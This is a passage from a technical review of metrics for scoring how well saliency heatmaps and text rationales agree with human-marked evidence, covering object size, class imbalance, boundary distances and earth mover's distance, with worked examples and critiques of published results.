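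The larger objects were also less often hidden behind others, so those questions may have been easier, and *CLEVR-XAI* attributes the rise to difficulty. The network's confidence can't account for much of it, since Grad-CAM reached only 10% on questions that the network answered with near certainty. But scores for plain gradient maps, which are fine rather than coarse, also rose, from 49% to 82%. Fine maps are evidently affected by size too, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of Grad-CAM's gain came from its grid.

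### Corrections for size

Reporting by size band is the simplest correction. Reinke and colleagues recommend it and show four images whose mean Dice of 0.82 hides a much poorer result on the only small structure. Bands make the effect of size visible but don't remove it. In a band of squares 3 to 10 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift still gives scores from 0.50 to 0.82. Narrower bands would reduce this range, but they contain fewer images, so their averages are noisier. Size is also related to content. If the smallest band contains mostly nodules and the largest mostly enlarged hearts, a difference between the bands could come from size or disease.

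Pooling the pixels of all images before computing a score gives larger regions more weight, which is the opposite of correcting for size. If a map misses a region of 9 pixels entirely in one image and matches a region of 900 pixels perfectly in another, the mean IoU is 0.50 and the pooled IoU is 0.99. According to Reinke and colleagues, the popular software library TorchMetrics pools Dice this way by default, so a researcher may do it unintentionally.

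**Dividing the energy share by the region's share of the image** shows how concentrated the map is on the evidence. A score of 1 means that the evidence region is, on average, as bright as the whole image. The evidence in the running example covers 2% of the image, so Map A scores 1.00/0.02 = 50 and Map B scores 20, if all highlighted pixels count equally. The drawback is that the highest possible score depends on the region's size. It is 1 divided by the area share, which gives 100 for evidence covering 1% of the image and 2 for evidence covering half of it. A map with a fifth of its energy on the small region would score 20, ten times as much as a perfect map of the large one. An average over images therefore mostly reflects the smallest regions, the opposite of the distortion that pooling causes.

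An older form of this correction divides the average value per pixel outside the region by the average inside. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) introduced this ratio to measure how much a network relies on an object's surroundings, so it treated a high value as a finding about the network, not a fault in its map. The paper also cautions that a box around a slim, tilted object, such as an aeroplane taking off, includes a lot of sky, so some pixels counted as inside are context.

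This ratio has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if the map has nothing positive inside the region. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) had this problem with maps that contain negative values, and made all the values positive before computing the ratio. Its own method was slightly behind on mean average precision, which depends on the order of the pixels, but ahead of all the others on the modified ratio. Which method localises objects best therefore depends on the metric, and the researchers had adapted one of the two metrics to the maps.

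**Size matching** highlights the highest-valued pixels, as many as the evidence region contains, and reports the share that fall inside the region. There are then as many false positives as false negatives, so precision, recall and Dice are equal. This removes the ceiling, because the highlighted region is the same size as the evidence. CLEVR-XAI uses this score under the name relevance rank accuracy, and *Restricting the Flow* uses it with bounding boxes on ImageNet.

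Matching the sizes supplies the size of the evidence, which the model never produced. Like every top-k rule, it also ignores whether a map is concentrated or diffuse, so both Gaussian heatmaps score a perfect 1.00. Small regions remain harder to score well on than large ones. On CLEVR-XAI, Grad-CAM's size-matched score was 0.01 or less for half of the questions, while its median for objects above 1,000 pixels was 0.58. If the peak of a smooth blob lies slightly to one side of a small object, all of the top pixels can miss it.

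CLEVR-XAI reports that its two scores rank the methods in largely the same order, and this is true over all questions. For the larger objects, though, plain gradient maps rank fourth by energy share (0.82) but tie with Grad-CAM for eighth by the size-matched score (0.55). This fits the criticism in *Restricting the Flow* that a few extreme values can dominate a gradient map.

Large boxes cause a different problem, since a map can hardly miss them and they often contain much background. *Restricting the Flow* therefore used only the 11,849 validation images whose boxes covered less than 33% of the picture, and *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) adopted the same limit. The results of both apply only to objects of that size. The second paper's method beat the best earlier one by 0.12 to 0.13, which the paper took as validation that its maps are consistent with human cognition.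 However, a box shows only where an object is, and nobody recorded which part of the object people used. *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (2022) has the same gap, since it treats overlap with the outline of the liver as a proxy for agreement with a human explanation.

### Spurious regions and diagnostic parts

*CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses IoU instead of the pointing game, on the grounds that the pointing game overlooks attention to spurious regions. For example, a network might recognise a boat from both the boat and the water. If the brightest pixel is on the hull, the map scores 1 in the pointing game, regardless of how much attention falls on the water.

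CAMAL trains a network to raise the average value of its Grad-CAM map inside an object's outline and lower it outside. The evaluation covered breast ultrasound scans and images of pets and flowers, used six network designs, and compared CAMAL with training on rougher regions derived from CLIP. The differences in IoU are large. For ResNet-18 on pets, CAMAL scored 67.1% and the comparison method 2.5%.

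IoU against a whole outline penalises a network for using only the diagnostic part of an object. Suppose a network tells dog breeds apart by the head, which fills a fifth of the dog's outline. A perfect map of this network would have a precision of 1 but an IoU of 0.20. People might well use the head too, since ClickMe players mostly painted the faces of animals. If they do, training the network to spread its map over the whole dog would raise its IoU while making it less like a person. CLEVR-XAI deliberately avoids such scores and requires only that most of the relevance fall inside the object.

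The accuracy figures in *CAMAL* partly support this reply. Hundal and colleagues found CAMAL more accurate than the comparison method in only half of the 18 combinations of network and dataset. On pets, SwinV2 reached an IoU of 73.2% with CAMAL and 5.1% without it. Its accuracy was 90.6% with CAMAL and 91.5% without it, so the network didn't need the extra overlap, whatever it represents, to name the breed.

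But reliance on a diagnostic part is unlikely to explain an IoU of 2.5%. Either the part would have to be a fortieth of the animal, or most of the highlighted area would have to lie outside the animal. The example maps support the second explanation, since the comparison networks often highlight the edges of the picture. CAMAL's maps also did better when Hundal and colleagues restored pixels to a blank image in order of importance, with a 35% higher area under the curve of the network's confidence. The objection to the pointing game is therefore sound, and these networks may well illustrate it, but only a pointing-game score for the same maps could show that the pointing game would have missed the difference.

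Precision or the energy share would address the objection without IoU's fault. Both fall when a map highlights the water around a boat, but not when it highlights only a dog's head. Recall separately measures how much of the marked region the map covers. Low recall counts against the model only if the human reference records the evidence people used, which clicks may do but an outline of the whole object doesn't.

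### Saliency-Bench under both scores

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports both IoU and pointing-game scores, so it can be used to check how often the choice between them matters in practice. It compares six heatmap methods on eight datasets, using two networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. The 2023 preprint describes how the human references were made. Five annotators marked the areas they considered relevant for telling men from women and natural from urban scenes. Radiologists had outlined the lung nodules, and a radiologist had checked the outlines of the pancreatic tumours. The reference is the outline of the whole object for pets and everyday objects, and a box for prohibited items in luggage scans. The references for human actions come from an existing set of visual explanations.

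The comparison included Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, and Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes, and RISE does something similar with many random masks. The table averages the published scores over the eight datasets.

| Method | IoU, ResNet-18 | Pointing game, ResNet-18 | IoU, VGG-19 | Pointing game, VGG-19 |
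|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.306 | 0.362 | 0.274 | 0.344 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.294 | 0.289 | 0.259 | 0.302 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.291 | 0.344 | 0.244 | 0.307 |
| Occlusion | 0.261 | 0.366 | 0.234 | 0.338 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.236 | 0.344 | 0.212 | 0.331 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.229 | 0.358 | 0.204 | 0.328 |

By IoU, the methods rank in the same order for both networks. Switching to the pointing game moves Integrated Gradients from second place to last with both networks, and Grad-CAM from last to third or fourth. RISE stays in the top two throughout, so a reader who only wanted a method that usually does well would choose it under either metric.

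The results for single datasets are less stable. The same method scores best on both metrics in 7 of the 16 combinations of dataset and network. On the luggage scans with ResNet-18, Grad-CAM has the lowest IoU of the six methods (0.124) and the highest pointing-game score (0.698). A coarse blob centred on a small object should produce this pattern. On the pictures of men and women, Integrated Gradients has the highest IoU and the lowest pointing-game score.

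Some of these disagreements are probably noise. In that last case, Integrated Gradients leads RISE on IoU by only 0.003. The pancreas dataset has 361 images, 15% of them for testing, so one image changes a hit rate there by about two percentage points. The fall of Integrated Gradients is less likely to be noise because it is consistent across two networks. Neither the definition of IoU nor the implementation details give the threshold, so it is unknown how much the IoU ranking depends on it.

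Zhang and colleagues conclude that RISE and Grad-CAM are consistently the most reliable methods. For RISE, this holds under both metrics. For Grad-CAM, it is defensible under the pointing game but not under IoU, where Grad-CAM has the lowest average with both networks. They also write that Grad-CAM tends to do better than the other methods on the two medical datasets, but their results contradict this. On those datasets, its IoU is the lowest of the six methods with both networks, and its pointing-game score never ranks above fifth.

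They checked how well the metrics agree by correlating them separately for each method. With ResNet-18, the correlation between IoU and the pointing game ranged from 0.09 for Input×Gradient to 0.85 for Integrated Gradients. A correlation within one method can't show whether two metrics rank the methods alike. Integrated Gradients, for example, has the highest correlation but also the largest change in rank between the two metrics.

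## Scores when the evidence fills little of the image

Several common scores count true negatives (TN), unlike the overlap and peak scores. This matters because evidence usually fills only a small share of an image, which is called *class imbalance*. In the running example, 98% of the pixels are background.

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all pixels
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)
- Balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2

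The table gives these scores for Map A, Map B and a blank map that highlights nothing.

| | Map A | Map B | Blank map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Specificity | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The blank map has higher accuracy than B, even though B covers all the evidence. The blank map also has perfect specificity, because it highlights no pixels and so has no false positives. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem, because a blank map and a fully highlighted one both score 0.50, the same as random guessing.

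However, false positives barely lower balanced accuracy when the background is this large. B has 300 false positives and only 200 true positives, but the false positives cover 3% of the background and lower its score by only 0.015. A misses 100 pixels, half of the evidence, which lowers its score by 0.25. Missing one evidence pixel lowers the score as much as wrongly highlighting 49 background pixels.

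AUC has the same weakness. It is the probability that a randomly chosen evidence pixel has a higher value than a randomly chosen background pixel, with ties counted as half. For a map with only two values, it equals balanced accuracy. Eye-movement researchers use several variants, which differ in how they choose the background pixels. Suppose the 200 highest values in a chest X-ray's heatmap all lie on a text label in the corner, and the next 200 lie on the disease. Each disease pixel still outranks 9,600 of the 9,800 background pixels, so the AUC is 0.98.

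Average precision shows the problem. It is the mean of the precision at each evidence pixel as the threshold falls. At the first disease pixel, only 1 of the top 201 pixels is evidence, and at the last, 200 of the top 400 are. Averaged over all 200 disease pixels, the precision is 0.31.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four pixel counts:

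MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

According to *An Overview of General Performance Metrics of Binary Classifier Systems* (2014), Brian Matthews introduced the Matthews correlation coefficient in 1975 to assess predictions of protein structure. It is the Pearson correlation between two sets of zeros and ones, here the thresholded map and the evidence region. A perfect match scores 1, a random map scores about 0, and an exactly inverted map scores −1.

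The MCC is higher for Map A (0.70) than for Map B (0.62), whereas balanced accuracy is higher for B. The MCC formula includes true negatives, but they can't dominate the score, because as the background grows and the other three counts stay the same, the MCC approaches the square root of precision times recall, which is 0.71 for A and 0.63 for B.

Reinke and colleagues illustrate the same disagreement with an imbalanced dataset. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are high despite many false positives, and only the MCC reveals the problem. They list AUC among the other affected metrics.

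### The same discrimination in two images

Two example images have 10,000 pixels each. The evidence covers 200 pixels in one and 4,000 in the other. In both, the map highlights 90% of the evidence and 10% of the background, so it has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1.

| | 200 evidence pixels | 4,000 evidence pixels |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 180 | 3,600 |
| False positives | 980 | 600 |
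| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| IoU | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| MCC | 0.35 | 0.79 |

A researcher who reported IoU would probably call the map a failure on the first image and a success on the second, though it separates evidence from background equally well in both. If *p* is the share of the image that the evidence fills (its *prevalence*), then

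precision = 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

When *p* is 2%, the background is 49 times the size of the evidence, so even a tenth of it swamps the true positives.

To reach a precision of 0.86 on the first image while still finding 180 evidence pixels, the map's false positives would have to fall from 980 to 30. This large improvement in locating the evidence would raise balanced accuracy only from 0.90 to 0.95.

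### Which question each score answers

Statisticians disagree about whether a score should depend on prevalence. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) argues for AUC because it barely changes with prevalence, apart from small fluctuations when prevalence is extremely low. This stability makes it easier to compare model maps across findings of different sizes, such as lung nodules and enlarged hearts.

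The objection to such scores is that they omit information the researcher needs. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) says that the true positive rate and specificity give only a partial perspective because they are invariant to prevalence. In the image with 200 evidence pixels, 84% of the pixels the map highlights are background. A radiologist who wants to know whether the network relied on something irrelevant needs that figure, and a balanced accuracy of 0.90 does not show it.

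The right score depends on the claim being tested. AUC and balanced accuracy measure how well a map separates evidence from background. Precision measures how much of the highlighted area people marked as relevant, and average precision summarizes this across thresholds. IoU and the MCC combine precision with how much of the evidence the map covers. A claim that a model and people use the same evidence implies that the model uses little else, so AUC or balanced accuracy alone can't support it when the evidence fills little of the image. A claim that maps match people better for one disease than for another needs a score that doesn't depend on how much of the image the disease fills.

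But balanced accuracy is independent of prevalence only if the true and false positive rates stay the same, and for heatmaps they often don't. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) held both rates fixed and found that balanced accuracy did not change with prevalence, while F1 (another name for Dice) rose with it and the MCC fell when prevalence was very low or very high. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* applied a fixed cut-off to each model's predicted probabilities and found that balanced accuracy did change with prevalence, probably because the rates changed.

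Map B shows how this can happen with heatmaps. Its false positives form a border around the evidence, and their number depends on how coarse the map is, not on how much background the photograph includes. Adding a blank margin that doubles the image's width and height cuts B's false positive rate from 3.1% to 0.8% and raises its balanced accuracy from 0.98 to above 0.99, but leaves its precision and IoU unchanged. Cropping the image to fewer than 800 pixels around B's rectangle would put A ahead on balanced accuracy, although neither map has changed. IoU is therefore more comparable across images with different amounts of background when false positives cluster around the evidence, and balanced accuracy is more comparable when they are scattered evenly over the background.

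### Words instead of pixels

Researchers make the same comparison for text. People mark the words that justify an answer, called a *rationale*, and researchers compare these with the words a model highlights. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) collected seven datasets with such rationales and proposed three agreement metrics, which the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) still describes as ways to evaluate explanations.

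- **Token F1** is Dice with tokens (words or parts of words) in place of pixels.
- **Span IoU F1** compares runs of consecutive words. A highlighted run counts as a match if its IoU with a human-marked run is above 0.5, and the score combines the precision and recall of these matches.
- **Average precision** ranks the tokens by the model's scores, as it does for pixels, and needs no threshold.

Suppose a person marks two phrases of five words each in a film review. One model highlights one whole phrase and nothing else. Its token F1 and span IoU F1 are both 0.67. A second model highlights the first, third and fifth words of each phrase, perhaps because the words between them are "the" and "of". Its token F1 is higher, at 0.75, but its span IoU F1 is 0, since each highlighted run is one word long and has an IoU of only 0.2 with the phrase.

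This kind of disagreement occurs in ERASER's own results. DeYoung and colleagues trained a model that selects words from a film review and then judges the review from those words alone. Training it on human rationales as well as labels improved its agreement with people as measured by span IoU F1, which rose from 0.012 to 0.124, but reduced it as measured by token F1, which fell from 0.322 to 0.285.

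### How much of a text people mark

The share of the input that people mark as evidence varies as much in text as in images. In ERASER's training data, people marked about 1.3% of the words in clinical trial articles averaging 4,761 tokens, and about 27% in two datasets of very short texts. DeYoung and colleagues also gave tokens random scores, and the results show how much average precision depends on this share.

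| | Clinical trials | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text marked | 1.3% | 27% |
| Average precision, random scores | 0.014 | 0.594 |
| Average precision, attention weights | 0.506 | 0.606 |

Attention scores 36 times as high as random scoring on the clinical trials but barely above it on the commonsense questions, even though its raw score is higher on the questions. In theory, random scoring should give the share of marked words. It gives almost exactly that on the trials but more than twice that on the questions, and luck in ranking a few words seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Attention's agreement with people on the trials also does not show that it is faithful to the model, since deleting the words with the most attention did not lower the model's confidence.

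Some researchers choose Cohen's kappa to deal with class imbalance, but imbalance strongly affects kappa too. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the rest so that a perfect match scores 1. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked four large language models to classify texts and name the words that supported the answer. They preferred kappa to F1 partly because imbalance strongly affects F1. Between the two example images above, F1 rises from 0.26 to 0.88 and kappa rises from 0.24 to 0.79.

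Brandl and Eberle report kappa mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English sentences from film reviews, which average 21 tokens, but only 0.12 to 0.24 for climate claims, whose texts average 200. They attribute the low agreement on climate claims to the difficulty of the task, which is plausible, since people also agreed with each other only moderately there (0.36). But if people marked a smaller share of the longer texts, as in ERASER, kappa would have been lower even with equally good discrimination.

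Scores that depend on prevalence can also mislead when people mark only part of the evidence. ERASER's rationales often justify an answer without including all the evidence for it. In its validation data, the original annotations cover 7% of the text in film reviews, while those in a smaller set, where annotators marked all the evidence, cover 19%. If the two sets of reviews are alike, a model that highlighted exactly the complete evidence would have a precision of about 0.39 against the original annotations and a balanced accuracy of about 0.94. The precision would be low because the original annotations are incomplete, so balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on prevalence, would be less misleading here.

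AUC can mislead in text as well, particularly when researchers report it as a percentage improvement. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains a classifier's decisions by having a language model rewrite parts of each text. On ungrammatical sentences, the method had an AUC of 0.598 for finding the words that people had marked, which the paper reports as 135% better than LIME, a standard method that deletes words at random. That puts LIME at about 0.25, far below the 0.5 that random scores would get, so most of the improvement only brings the AUC up to chance. The paper also reports average precision, and notes that methods that credit whole phrases, as LIME-LLM does, tend to have lower precision when people mark only a few words.

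Reporting precision and recall separately shows such differences. In *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), the language model Llama-3.1-8B highlighted the passages that made a document relevant to a search. On average over one document collection, its best precision was 0.46 and its recall 0.72, which the paper interprets as a tendency to highlight too much. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) report more measures: average precision, IoU, and precision, recall and F1 at several fixed shares of the text.

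### Recent rationale studies that report all three scores

Two recent studies report a span score, token F1 and average precision for the same models, and in both studies some models rank differently depending on the metric.

| | Span IoU F1 | Token F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Film reviews* | | | |
| Trained on human rationales | 0.144 | 0.514 | 0.670 |
| RTP, trained without them | 0.203 | 0.466 | 0.567 |
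| *Hate speech* | | | |
| MRP, words most annotators marked | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| MRP, words any annotator marked | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |

The film review results come from Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*. Their span score has the same name as ERASER's, but it averages the best IoU of each run instead of counting the runs whose best IoU is above 0.5. Their method, RTP, encourages long runs of highlighted words. It scores higher than the model trained on human rationales on the span score, but lower on both token scores. They suggest that this supervised model did worse on spans because the test rationales were more extensive than the training ones. On a second dataset, of biology abstracts, the supervised model led on all three scores, though only narrowly on spans.

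In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the language model BERT to detect hate speech, using posts in which three annotators had marked the offending words. One of their training methods, MRP, has the model predict hidden parts of the human rationales before it learns to classify posts. With this method, training on every word that any annotator marked, rather than only those most of them marked, more than tripled the span score and slightly raised token F1, but cut average precision by two-thirds. A model would produce this pattern if it highlighted roughly the right words but gave its highest scores to the wrong ones, as in the heatmap that peaks on the X-ray label.

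Muscato and colleagues conclude that training on "softer" data, which preserve disagreement between annotators, consistently improves agreement with people. For MRP on these posts, that holds for the best softer versions under span IoU F1 and token F1, but under average precision every softer version in their main results does worse than the majority-vote one. Each version was trained with a single random seed, although a drop from 0.745 to 0.239 is large for chance variation. Their comparison between training methods gives the same result on all three scores. The best models trained with SRA, which pushes the model's attention towards the human rationales during classification training, beat the best MRP models on both these English posts and a Portuguese dataset.

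## Boundary and distance scores

IoU, Dice, precision and balanced accuracy don't depend on where the pixels are, so shuffling the pixels of a map and a human reference in the same way would leave these scores unchanged. Suppose the human reference is a square of 20 by 20 pixels. One map covers the square plus a strip two pixels wide along one side, and another covers the square plus a line one pixel wide that sticks out 40 pixels. Both maps add 40 pixels, so both have an IoU of 0.91 and a Dice of 0.95, despite their different outlines. Reinke and colleagues show five predictions of very different shapes that all have the same Dice.

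Overlap scores are also insensitive to differences in the outlines of large objects, as the shifted squares showed. *Boundary IoU* (Cheng, Girshick and colleagues, 2021) compared outlines that two people had drawn independently around the same objects. The two outlines were about equally far apart for a fridge and for a wing with less than a hundredth of the fridge's area, but their IoU was 0.97 for the fridge and 0.81 for the wing.

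### Scores that compare outlines

Segmentation researchers deal with both problems by comparing outlines. For each pixel on one region's outline, they measure the distance to the nearest pixel on the other's, then do the same in the opposite direction.

- The **Hausdorff distance** is the largest of these distances.
- The **95th-percentile Hausdorff distance** replaces the maximum with the 95th percentile, so that a few stray pixels can't decide the score.
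- The **average surface distance** is the mean of all the distances.
- The **normalised surface distance** is the share of the two outlines that lies within a chosen tolerance of the other outline.
- **Boundary IoU** keeps only the pixels of each region that lie within a chosen distance of its own outline, and computes the IoU of the two resulting bands.

A perfect match scores 0 on the first three and 1 on the last two. A blank map has no outline, so researchers have to decide separately how to penalise it.

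In the running example, suppose Map B's rectangle is centred on the evidence as closely as whole pixels allow. It extends 5 rows above and below the evidence, 2 columns to the left and 3 to the right. Its farthest corner is √(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.8 pixels from the evidence. Map A stops 10 columns short of the right edge. The last column of the table adds one stray highlighted pixel to Map B, 40 pixels from the evidence.

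| | Map A | Map B | Map B with stray pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Hausdorff distance | 10.0 | 5.8 | 40.0 |
| 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance | 10.0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Average surface distance | 2.3 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Normalised surface distance, tolerance 2 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Normalised surface distance, tolerance 6 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Boundary IoU, band of 3 pixels | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

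B scores better than A on Hausdorff distance, which reverses their IoU order. A scores better on average surface distance, because most of its outline coincides with the edge of the evidence and none of B's does. On normalised surface distance, A scores better at a tolerance of 2 pixels and B at 6. Switching from overlap scores to boundary scores therefore doesn't settle which map agrees better with the person.

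The stray pixel raises B's Hausdorff distance from 5.8 to 40 but lowers its IoU by only 0.001. Karagoz and colleagues also found the Hausdorff distance unstable. The percentile version avoids this problem, but it can hide a small region that a researcher is looking for. If B also highlighted a four-pixel patch on a hospital's text label 40 pixels away, its 95th-percentile distance would rise only from 5.4 to 5.8. Reinke and colleagues say that whether outliers should count depends on the research question.

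The tolerance and the band width should reflect how much outlines differ between people. Cheng and colleagues set the band at 2% of the image's diagonal because, at that width, two experts' outlines of everyday objects had a median Boundary IoU above 0.9. They cite earlier work showing that two people's outlines seldom lie more than 1% of the diagonal apart, whatever the object's size. Findings such as pulmonary oedema, for which the REFLACX radiologists' ellipses barely overlapped, would need a much larger tolerance.

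Adding Boundary IoU to an evaluation can reverse the conclusion about whether software outlines large or small objects better. Cheng and colleagues gave the standard network Mask R-CNN the correct box around each object. Its average precision based on ordinary IoU was 66.0 for large objects and 44.9 for small ones. When each outline also had to pass on Boundary IoU, the score for large objects fell to 25.9, while the score for small ones barely changed, at 44.8.

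### Whether a heatmap has an outline

Mask R-CNN is trained to draw outlines, but a heatmap has an outline only after someone applies a threshold, and the outline changes with the threshold. This can reverse a ranking by Hausdorff distance, as it did for IoU. In the threshold example, the narrow Gaussian heatmap is closer to the disc than the wide one at a threshold of 20% of the maximum (0.8 versus 11.5 pixels), but farther from it at 80% (6.0 versus 2.0 pixels).

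The outline also depends on how the researcher enlarges the map. Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues (2021) point out in *F-CAM* that one cell of a class activation map can cover 32 by 32 pixels, and that interpolating between cells gives inaccurate boundaries. Suppose only one such cell is active. Copying its value to every pixel it covers gives a square of 1,024 pixels. Linear interpolation with a threshold of 50% gives a rounded diamond of about 630 pixels, whose edge is up to 9 pixels from the square's. The two regions have an IoU of only about 0.61, although both come from the same cell value in the same network. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) proposes spreading each cell's value over the image as a Gaussian, which would give yet another outline.

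Cheng and colleagues measured how much a coarse grid alone can lower scores by reducing human-drawn object masks to 28 by 28 cells and enlarging them again. For large objects, average precision was 95.0 with ordinary IoU but 73.0 with Boundary IoU. On a dataset of high-resolution street scenes, the scores were 91.4 and 55.9, respectively. Each 28 by 28 grid covered just one object, whereas a class activation map usually has fewer cells for the whole image, so the grid would probably affect its boundary score even more.

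Sharper maps don't necessarily solve this. *FeatUp* (2024) enlarges a frozen network's features from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 before computing the class activation map. Belharbi and colleagues train a decoder that uses the colours of nearby pixels to fit the map to the object's edges. Either method could improve a boundary score without changing what the classifier relies on. XRAI and LIME also produce maps with crisp edges, but those edges come from the software that divided the image into segments.

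A boundary score can still be useful if its tolerance is wider than the error the grid introduces. On a 7 by 7 grid over a 224 by 224 image, the centre of the nearest cell can be up to 23 pixels from a small lesion. A map could fail only because of its low resolution if the tolerance is smaller than that. With a larger tolerance, the score mostly measures rough location, which can be measured without an outline.

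### When the edge is the evidence

In some tasks, people do rely on an edge. Radiologists judge a breast mass partly by its margin, which may be well defined, blurred or covered in spikes. *Automatic Breast Lesion Classification by Joint Neural Analysis of Mammography and Ultrasound* (2020) reports that Grad-CAM maps of malignant lesions highlight the boundaries, especially irregular ones, in agreement with radiologists' practice. The evidence is example images from the training data, with no agreement score.

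A boundary score would not test such a claim, because it can't distinguish a network that relies on the tumour's margin from one that uses the whole tumour. Suppose a tumour is a disc with a radius of 20 pixels, and a map highlights only the outermost 3 pixels. The map's IoU with an outline of the whole tumour is 0.28. Its Boundary IoU with a 3-pixel band is 1, but a map that highlights the entire tumour also scores 1. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest taking the lower of IoU and Boundary IoU, which would give the margin map 0.28, penalising it for ignoring the interior.

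Marking the margin itself as the evidence region works better. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues did this in *IAIA-BL* (2021) for a network that classifies the margins of breast masses by comparing parts of each mammogram with typical examples. A radiologist marked the margin, circling the most prominent spikes. The agreement metric was the share of the map's top 5% of pixels that fell inside the marked area, which is precision with a top-k threshold. Barnett and colleagues rejected IoU because each typical example needs to match only part of a margin. Their maps came from a 14 by 14 grid. The follow-up, *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024), compares mammograms with examples at several scales to capture finer detail.

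### Earth mover's distance

In other tasks, the exact edge is unimportant, but how far a map misses the target matters. If one map highlights the tissue beside a lung nodule and another highlights a corner of the film, both have an IoU of 0. The first may be as close as a coarse grid allows, whereas the second suggests that the network relied on something irrelevant.

The *earth mover's distance* (EMD) captures this difference without needing a threshold or an outline. It treats the two maps as piles of earth of equal total mass and finds the cheapest way to turn one into the other. If *f*ᵢⱼ is the mass moved from pixel *i* of the model map to pixel *j* of the human map, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them, then

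EMD = min Σ *f*ᵢⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

where every pixel of the model map sends out all its mass and every pixel of the human map receives exactly its share. With a total mass of 1, the result is the average distance moved.

If all highlighted pixels have equal mass, half of Map A's mass has to move 10 columns to the right, so its EMD is 5.0 pixels. Map B's is about 3, so B scores better, as it did on Hausdorff distance. EMD weights distance by mass, so the stray pixel, which holds only 1/501 of the mass, adds less than 0.1 to B's score.

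Earth mover's distance (EMD) penalizes missing evidence only lightly if there is mass nearby to fill the gap. Bylinskii and colleagues set a random 75% of the above-average pixels in people's fixation maps to zero. This moved EMD 17% of the way from a perfect score to the score of a uniform map, and moved AUC 60% of the way. Maps that spread their mass over a wide area score badly on EMD because it counts how far the excess mass must be moved.

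EMD also favours maps that predict a location between the places people looked. Suppose people look equally often at two places 40 pixels apart, and each place appears on the human map as a Gaussian blob with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. A model map that matches one blob exactly and ignores the other has an EMD of 20, because half its mass has to move 40 pixels. A map with a single blob midway between them, where nobody looked, has an EMD of about 16. If the blobs were single points, the two maps would tie at 20. Bylinskii and colleagues found the same effect in their own tests, while the other metrics favoured the map that captured one of the places.

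This is a serious fault in a study of evidence, because a network that relies on one of two relevant objects shares some evidence with people, while one that relies on the background between them shares none. EMD can also give a fairly good score to a hedged map that ignores the image. In Bylinskii and colleagues' data, a blob in the middle of every picture had an average EMD of 3.72, not much worse than the 3.48 obtained when one person's fixations were used to predict everyone else's. A uniform map scored 6.35.

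A simpler score, the distance between the two maps' centres of mass, has this fault more severely. The centres of A and B are 5 pixels and half a pixel, respectively, from the centre of the evidence, but the blob between the two fixated places would get a perfect score. *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* uses the centre of mass to describe where a classifier's maps lie in the brain, and notes that an evenly spread map would have its centre near the middle of the image.

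### What changes when researchers use distance scores

The best evidence comes from models built to predict fixations. Bylinskii and colleagues ranked the models on a public benchmark by each metric and correlated the rankings. The rankings by EMD, AUC and three other metrics correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.98, so accounting for distance changed the order only modestly. The researchers suggest this is partly because EMD shares the other metrics' bias towards the image centre, and partly because the models' mistakes were mostly complete misses rather than slightly misplaced predictions. They expected the second reason might weaken as models improved.

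*XAI-TRIS* (2023) compared EMD with the energy share on computer-generated images containing simple block shapes, so the evidence is known exactly without a human reference. When the shapes varied in position and rotation, a convolutional network produced better maps than a plain fully connected one. For some heatmap methods, the gap was larger on the energy share than on EMD. The EMD scale may contribute, because *XAI-TRIS* divides the EMD by the largest distance possible in the image and subtracts the result from 1. On that scale, Maps A and B would score about 0.96 and 0.98.

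EMD also penalises a model that uses only part of the evidence, because mass has to move to the unused part. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) therefore also reports one minus the energy share, which does not penalise partial use.

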